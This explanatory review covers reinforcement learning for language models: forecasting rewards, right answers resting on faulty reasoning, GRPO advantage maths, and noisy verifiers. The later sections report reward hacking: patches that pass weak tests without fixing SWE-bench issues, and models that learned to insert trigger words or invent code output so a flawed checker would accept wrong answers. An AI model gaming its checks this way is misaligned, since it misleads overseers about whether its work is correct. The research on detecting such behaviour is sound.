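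### Market prices instead of outcomes

To reduce the noise, Levy also replaced the outcome with a prediction-market price. On a market such as Polymarket, a contract that costs 30 cents and pays $1 if an event happens implies a probability of about 30 per cent. Levy took the 512 yes-or-no questions with the highest trading volume, gave the models a short summary of relevant news, and rewarded them for agreeing with the current price. Levy measured agreement with a log score averaged over the probabilities that the price implied, where values nearer to zero are better. Levy trained on each question once and used the last 128 as the test.

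| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | −0.62 | |

All three small models ended up closer to the market than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model of the time. Training had rewarded exactly this agreement, so the result shows that they learned to imitate the market, but not whether they predicted events better. Their advantage also shrank with longer summaries, which helped Claude more. Levy later found that a few summaries contained the market price or something close to it, and calculated that this could have changed the gaps between models by at most 0.04 in the short-summary runs.

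Levy had first trained models on the outcomes of resolved questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus, but they learned to answer 50 per cent to every question. Levy attributes this to the noise in single outcomes. Normalisation on its own would push forecasts to the extremes, so it doesn't obviously explain this failure. The comparison with the price-trained models also doesn't isolate the effect of the training target, because those models received a summary, while the outcome-trained models had to look up old versions of Wikipedia articles.

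Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, analyse when a market price is a better training target than the event's outcome. They compare both with the event's hidden probability given what people knew at the time. A single outcome is always 0 or 1, so it is usually far from that probability, while a price is probably closer. With many similar events, the average outcome becomes more accurate than the price.

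Suppose a certain kind of event has a 70 per cent chance of happening and the market always prices it at 65 per cent. As an estimate of the true probability, a single outcome has a root-mean-square error of about $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3}\approx 0.46$, while the price is off by 0.05. The error in an average of $N$ outcomes is $0.46/\sqrt{N}$, which falls below 0.05 when $N$ exceeds 84. Prices are therefore more useful for rare events such as presidential elections than for events that recur often, where averaged outcomes are more accurate. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), describes the choice as trading variance for bias.

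Lee and colleagues add that a model trained only on prices will struggle to beat the market, and they recommend training on both prices and outcomes. In one existing method they describe, the developer counts a forecast as correct if it lies between the price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the price is 60 per cent and the event happens, that range is 60 to 75 per cent. The outcome still has some influence, but a single surprise can't move the forecast all the way to 0 or 100 per cent.

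### Learning from thousands of outcomes

Other researchers have trained good forecasters on outcomes alone. Turtel and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions, each with news headlines from before a randomly chosen date. They later added about 100,000 automatically generated questions. The reward was the negative Brier score. They used ReMax and GRPO without the division, both of which subtract a baseline without rescaling. Every test question's forecast date came after the last training question had resolved.

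Some of the same researchers trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated from news articles (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026, *Future-as-Label*). A separate language model with access to later news determined what had happened. The model being trained made four forecasts for each question, and the procedure subtracted their mean log score from each forecast's score without dividing by the standard deviation.

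| Study | Test questions | Brier score, before and after | Calibration error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025), ReMax | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
| Turtel and colleagues (2025), modified GRPO | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 → 0.192 | 0.089 → 0.054 |
| *Future-as-Label* | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| *Future-as-Label* | 500 generated from news | 0.243 → 0.198 | 0.173 → 0.060 |

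The ReMax result combines seven forecasts for each question. It beat OpenAI's much larger o1, which scored 0.202, but not the Polymarket price, which scored 0.151. Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. In simulated betting, the model profited mainly on questions with market prices near 50%.

The model in *Future-as-Label* also beat Qwen3-235B, a model seven times its size, on both sets of questions. Combining seven forecasts from the untrained model brought little or no improvement, so the gain from training didn't come from smoothing out the model's own randomness. However, the untrained model was a weak baseline. Its Brier score on the Metaculus questions was 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50 per cent.

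An untrained model that is badly overconfident can improve a great deal just by making its confidence estimates less extreme. Xu and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may get credit for correcting a distortion that simply adjusting the outputs could also remove. They call for comparing the two methods using the same data, model and computing budget.

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on events that hadn't happened yet. Every evening, the models searched the web and forecast the answers to 500 questions due to resolve the next day. The system stored the attempts, fetched the outcomes a day later, and updated the models with GRPO and a Brier reward. It excluded about a third of the questions because it couldn't retrieve their answers by then.

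After eight days, Han and colleagues tested every daily version of each model on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy generally rose, while Brier scores and calibration error fell. If they kept GRPO's usual division, calibration may still have improved because the eight days supplied only about 2,600 scored questions, and the bias becomes strong only once a model's forecasts have narrowed. Han and colleagues also cite Jeen and others, who trained a 120-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 10,000 resolved questions and improved its performance on a Metaculus benchmark.

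These experiments suggest that single outcomes can train a good forecaster if there are thousands of them and the reward preserves the size of rare losses. Levy's 512 coin flips met neither condition. The studies differ in models, data and tools, so they don't establish how many questions are enough.

### Do single outcomes teach models to rationalise?

Noise may also affect the reasoning behind a forecast. Xu and colleagues write that rewarding a single realised outcome "can induce outcome-rationalizing reasoning", meaning arguments that fit the result instead of the evidence available beforehand. They give no source for this claim, but the remedies they then discuss come from *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026).

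Singh and colleagues report that training on a proper score should in principle produce calibrated forecasts but makes calibration worse in practice. They attribute this to noise from random outcomes and damage to the model's written reasoning. They tested it on estimates of a team's chance of winning an NFL (American football) game.

To remove the noise, the researchers replaced each game's result with the share of past games that teams had won from a similar position. Averaging over 400 comparable games keeps the typical error of that share to at most 0.025, whereas a single result from an even position misses by 0.5. To keep training from changing how the model reasons, they either had it answer directly or restricted the updates to its final forecast. The resulting forecasts matched the betting market in calibration and Brier score.

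These results show that the changes worked in a sport with many comparable games. They only indirectly support the survey's claim about rationalising. A model doesn't know the outcome when it writes its forecast, so it can't explain a known result as Baron and Hershey's subjects could. But if it gives a weak argument for the favourite and the favourite wins, training can reinforce the argument along with the forecast. Xu and colleagues describe this as a possible pathway. Over many games, training should undo this effect unless the weak argument tends to appear alongside good forecasts.

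Using past frequencies as a target also has limits. Few events have hundreds of close precedents, and Xu and colleagues point out that grouping merely similar situations brings back some of the noise.

### Scoring a forecast before the event

Chai and colleagues removed the outcome from the reward. They first checked 150 attempts by advanced agents at 30 open Polymarket questions by hand for errors such as overstated evidence or unsupported changes of probability. Attempts with errors predicted the right result about as often as those without. The sample is too small to show that the errors don't matter. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points would take about 390 independent attempts in each group, and these 150 shared only 30 outcomes.

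Their reward comes from a language model that grades each segment of an attempt without access to the result. It grades the searches, the use of evidence, the inferences, the probabilities and the notes that the agent carries forward, each on three criteria worth 0 to 2 points. The reward is the average score divided by the maximum, but a fatal fault such as an invented fact makes it −1. They gave the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 a tool for condensing its findings into notes, fine-tuned it on examples of the tool's use, and then trained it using the grades as the reward.

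| Version | Brier score, 126 Polymarket questions | Brier score, 229 ForecastBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| Untrained, with the note-taking tool | 0.193 | not reported |
| After fine-tuning | 0.162 | 0.192 |
| After training on grades with PPO | 0.147 | 0.151 |
| After training on grades with GRPO | 0.160 | 0.176 |

Most of the improvement on the Polymarket questions came from the tool and the fine-tuning, before any training on grades, while most of the improvement on ForecastBench, a regularly updated forecasting test, came from training on grades. The best version beat GPT-5.5 and two much larger open models on both, but it didn't reach the human benchmark of 0.134 on the Polymarket questions.

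The grades can be available immediately, whereas outcomes may take weeks or months. But the variance theorem guarantees the same average update only if a segment's grade equals its expected final reward. A grader that gives higher grades to cautious-sounding arguments would introduce a bias that more attempts couldn't remove. Chai and colleagues didn't train a version of their model on outcomes, so their results don't show which reward produces the better forecaster.

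## How often does a right answer rest on faulty reasoning, and does training reinforce it?

A forecast can fail through no fault of the forecaster, but a mathematics problem has a fixed answer, so luck there means a correct guess or errors that cancel out. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 per cent of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It guesses a quarter of the remaining 60 per cent correctly, which brings its score to 55 per cent. Lucky guesses make up 15 of those 55 points, or 27 per cent of its right answers.

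The share changes with what the model knows and what it has to choose from:

| Questions the model knows | Options | Right answers | Share of right answers due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 32.5% | 69% |
| 40% | 4 | 55% | 27% |
| 80% | 4 | 85% | 6% |
| 40% | 10 | 46% | 13% |
| 40% | 4, two of them obviously wrong | 70% | 43% |

*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) uses a similar model, in which faulty reasoning reaches the right option partly by random guessing and partly through a systematic preference for certain options. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training on answers that a program can check.) Adding wrong options makes a lucky guess less likely, but only plausible ones help much, because even faulty reasoning can rule out implausible ones.

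Real solutions can mix knowledge and guesses. To measure the problem, someone has to read solutions with right answers and look for faulty steps.

### What readers of the solutions found

Ding and colleagues had three models solve problems from DAPO-Math, a set of mathematics training problems, and used a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, to check the solutions with right answers. Between 20 and 40 per cent of these solutions, depending on the model, were flawed positives, meaning that the answer was right but the reasoning was faulty. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar rate from human reviewers, who read solutions to 100 problems that several models had answered correctly, without knowing which model had written each solution. The reviewers judged the reasoning spurious in 32 per cent of the solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter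 model trained with ordinary GRPO.

Multiple-choice questions produce more flawed positives. Ding and colleagues also checked a 32-billion-parameter model after outcome training. The judge flagged flawed reasoning in 11 to 16 per cent of the model's right answers on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, but in 46 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions. The model scored 51 per cent on that second test. If it either knew each answer or guessed at random, that score implies that it knew 35 per cent of the answers and that 32 per cent of its right answers were luck. Blind guessing could therefore explain much of the flawed reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, but not all of it.

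Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), in *Gazal-R1*, describe the same problem in medicine. They trained a model with GRPO on multiple-choice questions alone and saw it reach the right answer through illogical or factually wrong clinical reasoning. Their reward covered accuracy, format, length and repetition, but not whether the reasoning was sound. They didn't measure how often faulty reasoning led to a right answer.

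The rate is lower for stronger models on questions that are hard to guess. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to very difficult physics questions, leaving out multiple choice. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16 per cent) contained an error. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) is also fairly reassuring. In a random sample inspected by hand, valid reasoning, not chance, supported most right answers. But the paper gives no rate, and most right answers from the models Ding and colleagues tested also rested on valid reasoning.

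### How reliable are these counts?

The figures depend heavily on what counts as a flaw. Yeadon and colleagues counted any false step, then sorted the 24 errors by their role in the solution:

| Role of the error | Solutions |
|---|---|
| In a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired | 8 |
| In a side remark | 7 |
| In a calculation, but without effect on the requested answer | 7 |
| In the argument for the answer | 2 |

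Only the last two were lucky in the full sense. One was a question about whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model argued from the amplitude, a different quantity, and its answer of "down" happened to be correct. By this stricter standard, the rate among right answers falls from 16 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Ding and colleagues' definition covers any logically invalid step, so their 20 to 40 per cent probably includes many solutions whose errors didn't matter.

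Readers also disagree about where the errors are. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86 per cent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43 per cent on the exact step. In the main study, physicists labelled about three quarters of the solutions, and two language models labelled all of them through a structured debate. The lead author settled the disagreements, which included 16 of the 24 flawed solutions with right answers. When eight other language models read those 24 solutions without the reference answer, they flagged only about half on average.

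Ding and colleagues tested their judge, Qwen3-32B, on solutions with known labels. It found 91 per cent of the flawed positives, and 85 per cent of the solutions it flagged were flawed. If it did equally well on other solutions, a measured rate of 30 per cent would mean a true rate of about 28 per cent. Some smaller models were too strict. Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught 98 per cent of flawed positives, but nearly a third of its flags were wrong, and these models often flagged trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions.

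Other judges have been far too lenient. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, took 720 solutions with right answers and changed one number in the middle of each, leaving the final answer intact. Three judge models had accepted 93, 98 and 90 per cent of the originals, and they accepted 93, 98 and 92 per cent of the altered versions. Their verdicts also hardly changed when the researchers deleted the last quarter of the reasoning. That is harder to excuse than accepting the changed number, which could be read as a typing error because the later steps still use the original value.

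Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they graded the reasoning correctly. In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026), two language models independently graded the reasoning in 239 correct AIME solutions and agreed on 228. But Taşaltı and colleagues point out that two judges that both rely on the final answer will agree for the wrong reason.

### Stepping stones and a penalty

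To see how flawed positives change as a model learns, Ding and colleagues grouped questions by how often a model answered them correctly, treating rarely solved questions as an early stage of learning and often solved ones as a late stage. Flawed positives were most common in the early stages and much rarer in the late ones. The researchers concluded that rewarding flawed positives helps a weak model progress because it has few other right answers to learn from.

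This comparison covers different questions at one moment, and the pattern over the course of training was different. When Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding correct final answers, its accuracy rose steadily, but about 30 per cent of its right answers still rested on flawed reasoning. The number of flawed solutions earning full reward therefore grew along with the number of right answers.

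Their remedy, Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization (FAPO), uses a small judge model to detect flawed positives during training and reduces their reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{right answer, no flaw found} \\ 1-\lambda & \text{right answer, flaw found} \\ -1 & \text{wrong answer.} \end{cases}$$

By default $\lambda = 1$, so a flawed positive earns 0. GRPO encourages it if the group's mean reward is below 0 and discourages it if the mean is above 0. Suppose eight attempts include one sound solution, two flawed positives and five wrong answers. The mean reward is −0.5, so GRPO encourages the flawed positives. If the group later contains five sound solutions, two flawed positives and one wrong answer, the mean is +0.5 and GRPO discourages them. The developer doesn't have to schedule this change, because it happens when sound solutions outnumber wrong answers.

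The 32-billion-parameter model improved on every test Ding and colleagues report. For three of the tests they also measured the flawed share of right answers, and a person checked 20 right answers from each version of the model:

| Test | Accuracy, without → with the penalty | Flawed share according to the judge | Flawed solutions found by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% → 42.4% | 15.5% → 7.1% | 4 → 2 of 20 |
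| AIME 2025 | 29.5% → 33.5% | 10.9% → 1.7% | 1 → 0 of 20 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% → 53.1% | 45.7% → 42.0% | 10 → 7 of 20 |

The manual check agrees with the judge on the direction of the effect but is too small to confirm its size. Qwen3-32B provided both the labels for training the small judge and the final measurements, so the policy may have partly learned to avoid whatever Qwen3-32B marks as flawed. That can't explain the accuracy gains, which don't depend on a judge of reasoning. The penalty helped least on the multiple-choice test, where flawed positives were most common.

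The stepping-stone account also predicts that early penalties slow learning. When Ding and colleagues treated flawed positives as failures from the start in a preliminary trial, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up ahead of ordinary training. In later tests, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.6 with a penalty that took effect once there was one sound solution for every two wrong answers, compared with 36.8 with the default and 32.1 with no penalty. These results suggest that if flawed positives are useful stepping stones, the model needs them only briefly.

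### Why sound reasoning should win on average

Even without a penalty, flawed reasoning may lose out because it fails more often. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this into a theorem. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, $\beta$ the chance that unsound reasoning does, and $p$ the share of attempts with sound reasoning. The mean reward is $\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$. In a large group with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average advantages under GRPO are

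$$\text{sound: } \frac{\alpha-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{\beta-\mu}{\sigma} = -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$ and both kinds of reasoning occur, sound reasoning has a positive average advantage and unsound reasoning a negative one.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a question. It reasons soundly in 200 of them and is right 90 per cent of the time; it reasons unsoundly in the other 800 and is right 30 per cent of the time. Unsound reasoning produces 240 of the 420 right answers, or 57 per cent, but also 560 wrong ones. The average advantage is +0.97 for a sound attempt and −0.24 for an unsound one, so training favours sound reasoning even though most of the right answers it rewards come from unsound reasoning.

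Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the condition can fail. A model may have learned biases from its original training text, and if those biases happen to give the right answer, outcome training would reinforce them.

Even when the condition holds, training can reinforce some unsound reasoning, because $\beta$ is an average over every kind of it. In the example, the mean success rate is 42 per cent. A shortcut that works 60 per cent of the time beats that mean, so training reinforces it until the model's overall success rate exceeds 60 per cent. A solution whose errors always cancel gets the right answer every time, so it never falls below the mean.

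The theorem also applies only if the answer depends on the quality of the reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence on 40 tasks. They cut off the written reasoning at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. After outcome training, the answer depended less on the reasoning in 19 of the tasks. They also gave the reasoning to another model, with and without the question, and checked whether it reached the same answer both times. By that measure, the reasoning became less self-sufficient in 17 tasks.

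Where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer without writing reasoning improved accuracy about as much as training it to reason first. In such tasks the written reasoning has little effect on the answer, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ should be nearly equal and training should barely favour sound reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only in tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

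### Counting only well-reasoned answers

Wen and colleagues wanted to explain why outcome training often seems to add little. The usual measure is Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts gives the right answer. As $K$ grows, an untrained model often catches up with its trained version, which suggests that training only helps the model find solutions it could already produce.

But a large $K$ also makes it more likely that a right answer turns up by luck. Sixteen random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 99 per cent of the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would still include the right one 64 per cent of the time.

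Wen and colleagues therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if its chain of thought (the written reasoning) is sound as well. If $n$ attempts include $c$ right answers, of which $d$ have sound reasoning, then

$$\text{Pass@}K = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{K}}{\binom{n}{K}}, \qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1-\frac{\binom{n-d}{K}}{\binom{n}{K}}.$$

With ten attempts, four right answers and one sound solution, Pass@3 is 83 per cent and CoT-Pass@3 is 30 per cent.

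One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on outcomes, using an 8-billion-parameter judge that read each solution several times. On Pass@K, the original model caught up as $K$ grew. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was less clear on two easier mathematics tests, and it showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

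Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and found that the share of right answers reached by sound reasoning rose from the first steps. This conflicts with the constant 30 per cent that Ding and colleagues measured, though the two teams used different starting models and judges. Still, Wen and colleagues' model eventually answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, while a substantial fraction of its reasoning remained flawed.

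The results depend on the judge, which was one of the three that missed the changed numbers in the test by Taşaltı and colleagues. They also found that the average gap between Pass@K and CoT-Pass@K shrank from 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models to 4.1 points for newer ones. Newer models may reason more soundly, but that can't be established with a judge that misses planted errors. Leniency alone also doesn't explain the difference Wen and colleagues found between the trained and untrained models, unless the judge was more lenient towards one of them.

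In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models with the models they started from. Where the original models had enough room to finish their answers, training mainly made them right more often. Yang checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem within eight attempts, and only 5 held up after further attempts or a close reading. In most of the others, the original model solved the problem when given more attempts. Separately, language-model readers identified 26 steps that made a trained model's solution succeed where the original's had failed, and found all 26 in the original model's other attempts.

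This fits a modest version of Wen and colleagues' claim, in which training makes a model use sound reasoning more consistently but rarely teaches it new reasoning. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, likewise found that a billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent during training while its internal signals of reasoning mistakes grew no clearer. The gain was small, however, so there was little learning to detect.

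### When the only success may be a guess

Wen and colleagues' argument is weakest on hard questions. It assumes large groups that contain some sound reasoning, but a model facing a question it can't solve may produce eight unsound attempts, one of which happens to be right. If $k$ of $G$ attempts succeed, GRPO gives each success an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$. For a group of eight:

| Successes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
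|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The successes in a group receive a total of 2.65 whether there is one or seven, so a lone success receives all of it. If the model is only guessing on a four-option question, 90 per cent of groups contain at least one success and 27 per cent exactly one. If it is guessing a whole number from 0 to 999, fewer than 1 per cent of groups contain any.

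*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that giving guesses and reasoned answers the same weight can teach a model to guess. Comparing each attempt with the group's average limits this danger. If every attempt is a guess, guessing does no better than the average, so that question doesn't reinforce guessing in general. But if the right option is C, every attempt that answers C earns the reward, and the model can learn to give that letter without learning to solve the problem.

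*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) argues the opposite, that small groups give rare successes too little weight. It tests this on 50 questions from each of two datasets, all of which a model had answered correctly once in eight attempts. When the model attempted each question 128 times, it succeeded less than one time in eight on 24 questions from one dataset and 15 from the other. For a question with a true success rate of 2 per cent, the formula would give a success an advantage of 7, rather than the 2.65 it gives for one success in eight. On the remaining questions the model succeeded at least one time in eight, so many of the lone successes came from questions that were not especially hard for it. The comparison counted right answers without examining the reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the rare successes deserved extra weight.

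*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) studied questions that small models initially answered correctly less than 10 per cent of the time. Among those answered correctly at least once during training, accuracy on roughly half never improved much. GPT-5-mini graded the reasoning behind right answers from 0 to 5. Its grades were lower on hard questions than on easy ones, and lowest on the questions where accuracy never improved much. In one example, the model calculated the area of an irrelevant square, multiplied it by one eighth without a valid reason, and got 32, the correct volume of the region in the question.

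Chen and colleagues then fixed every group at one right attempt and seven wrong ones, reusing earlier successes where necessary. This gave each question a success with an advantage of 2.65 at every update. The model still improved on the questions it could learn before, though more slowly, and still didn't improve on the others. Unsound successes may not be the whole reason, because training on correct solutions from another source didn't close the gap either. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's internal representation of the unlearned questions, which produces updates that have little in common with those from other questions, so learning doesn't carry over.

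On this evidence, rewarding a lucky success on a hard question often has little effect on how the model answers that question later. But when training continued for much longer, the success rate on some of the hard questions rose sharply while performance on held-out problems fell, which is consistent with the model having memorised the answers.

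## What happens when the checker accepts wrong work?

A solution whose errors cancel out still reaches the right answer, but a checker can also reward a wrong answer. This happens most easily in programming, where a program can pass the few tests it is given without doing everything it should.

One task in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, involves passing a database password to another program. The password has to be text, so a correct patch converts a numeric password first. The project's own test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for the benchmark and ran them on 11,041 patches that 30 leading agents had written and the original tests had accepted. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (20 per cent), which lowered the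 top agent's score from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent.

### Auditing the tests

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write patches that pass the tests without solving the issue. Claude Sonnet 4 did this on 22.4 per cent of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the newer Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8 per cent. A patch counted as not solving the issue if it behaved differently from the developers' fix on any input tried. The rates were 8.2 and 21.8 per cent when only inputs mentioned in the issue were considered.

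These figures measure what a determined attacker can get past the tests. Rajan found in released training data that a model trying to solve the task makes fewer wrong patches that pass the tests. One open coding agent was trained on attempts that had passed their tests, which is success conditioning with the tests as the filter. Of 873 passing patches in that data that differed in wording from the reference fix, 6.9 per cent were wrong. In two other datasets the rates were 5.4 and 2.3 per cent. Language models made these judgements without human labels, and a second model's review gave a range of 6.4 to 10.5 per cent for the first figure.

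Stronger tests can also reject correct programs, an error called a false negative. When Rajan had a language model write tests to close the gaps, 61.9 per cent of the tests rejected the developers' own fix. Gupta and Joshi find that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers mostly make this kind of error. They reject 7 to 14 per cent of right answers on average, but at least 99 per cent of the answers they accept are right. Language models acting as judges tend instead to accept wrong answers, and on one set of mathematics problems a judge accepted a third of them.

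### Why random errors only weaken the signal

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between random and systematic checker errors. The probability of a random error depends only on whether the work is right or wrong, so a wrong program that passes once may well fail the next time. A systematic error depends on the question or on something in the response. For example, a test suite with a gap accepts the same wrong program every time.

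Let $f_+$ be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong work that the checker accepts, and $f_-$ the false-negative rate, the share of right work that it rejects. If the errors are random and the reward is 1 for accepted work and 0 otherwise, right work earns $1-f_-$ on average and wrong work earns $f_+$. The gap between them is

$$J = \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{right}] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{wrong}] = 1 - f_+ - f_-.$$

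If accepted work earns a reward of 1 and rejected work earns 0, a perfect checker gives a gap of 1 between the average rewards for right and wrong work. Random errors multiply this gap by $J$, which is 1 minus the share of wrong work accepted and the share of right work rejected. Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. A checker that accepts 20 per cent of wrong work and rejects 10 per cent of right work has a $J$ of 0.7.

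If a share $p of the attempts is correct, subtracting the mean reward gives correct work an average advantage of $J(1-p)$ and wrong work an average advantage of $-Jp$, the same form as in Wen and colleagues' theorem. Both are $J$ times their values with a perfect checker. Training therefore favours correct work when $J$ is positive, neither when $J$ is zero, and wrong work when $J$ is negative.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, so the gap becomes $J/\sigma$, and the checker's errors change $\sigma$ too. With the checker above and half the attempts right, $\sigma$ is still about 0.5 and the gap is 70 per cent of its error-free size. With a tenth of the attempts right, $\sigma$ rises from 0.30 to 0.44 and the gap falls to 47 per cent of its error-free size. False positives cause this drop because they shrink the gap most on questions where nearly every attempt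 is wrong, while false negatives shrink it most where nearly every attempt is right.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use this gap to derive how training progresses. In their model, training with any positive $J$ eventually reaches the same result as training with a perfect checker. With a $J$ of 0.5, it takes roughly twice as many steps.

### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the threshold on Qwen2.5-3B, a model that initially solved about 12.8 per cent of a set of Python problems. They trained it with GRPO for 1,410 steps, flipped the checker's verdicts at random, and averaged five runs for each setting:

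| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results change direction where the theory predicts. Training stopped while the noisy runs were still behind, so the results don't establish that those runs would eventually catch up. Rad and colleagues also prove that a common safeguard, a penalty for moving far from the original model, makes the final result depend on $J$. With that penalty, more training doesn't recover all of the loss.

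False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. A partial explanation is that when most attempts are wrong, false positives add more variation to the rewards than false negatives do, which makes the standard deviation $\sigma$ larger. In a large group at the start of this experiment, $J/\sigma$ would be 0.68 with the false positives and 1.56 with the false negatives.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. Each time a problem came up, there was a fixed probability that they would invert all the test results in its group of attempts together. The model trained without errors scored 89.0 on held-out problems. The average loss was under 1 point at error rates up to 20 per cent and 2 points at 30 per cent, and the score fell substantially from 40 per cent. These estimates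 are imprecise, and at 20 per cent the true effect could lie anywhere between a loss of 2.9 points and a gain of 1.8. Gupta and Joshi cite the study for a tolerance of 15 per cent, a figure from an earlier version.

Inverting a whole group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens with probability $e$, the average advantage is $(1-2e)$ times the correct one, which again equals $J$ because both error rates are $e$. Flipping single attempts can also scramble the ranking within a group. At a rate of 10 per cent, flipping single attempts lowered the best score from 90.0 to 86.4, while inverting whole groups lowered it only to 89.1.

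Some models tolerate less error than $J$ predicts. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers flipped the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 without reward errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent were flipped.

### Errors a model can learn to trigger

If one wrong program always passes, the checker's false-positive rate for that program is 1, so $J$ for it can't be above zero. Training then doesn't favor a correct program over it, even if the checker is accurate on average.

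Egashira and colleagues introduced such errors into a checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps. With a perfect checker, both models' accuracy rose from about 20 per cent to about 90 per cent.

| What the checker got wrong | Result |
|---|---|
| Flipped verdicts at random | Slower learning, mostly similar final accuracy |
| Rejected right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
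| Accepted answers close to the right one | Accuracy stalled |
| Accepted anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalled |
| Accepted anything containing "python" | Accuracy fell almost to zero |

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. Even when the checker rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

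The models learned to produce wrong answers that the checker accepted. With the tolerant checker, nearly every attempt earned a reward by about step 50, which left almost no differences in reward to learn from. The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different habits. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of an ordinary calculation, while a model rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like code and made up its output.

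To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a pattern $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of responses containing the pattern and $A^*$ is the advantage that a perfect checker would give. They tried many three-token phrases as triggers. If a phrase was common before training and its conditional advantage was negative, accuracy collapsed. If the conditional advantage was positive, accuracy stalled instead, even for some phrases that started out rare. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage died out.

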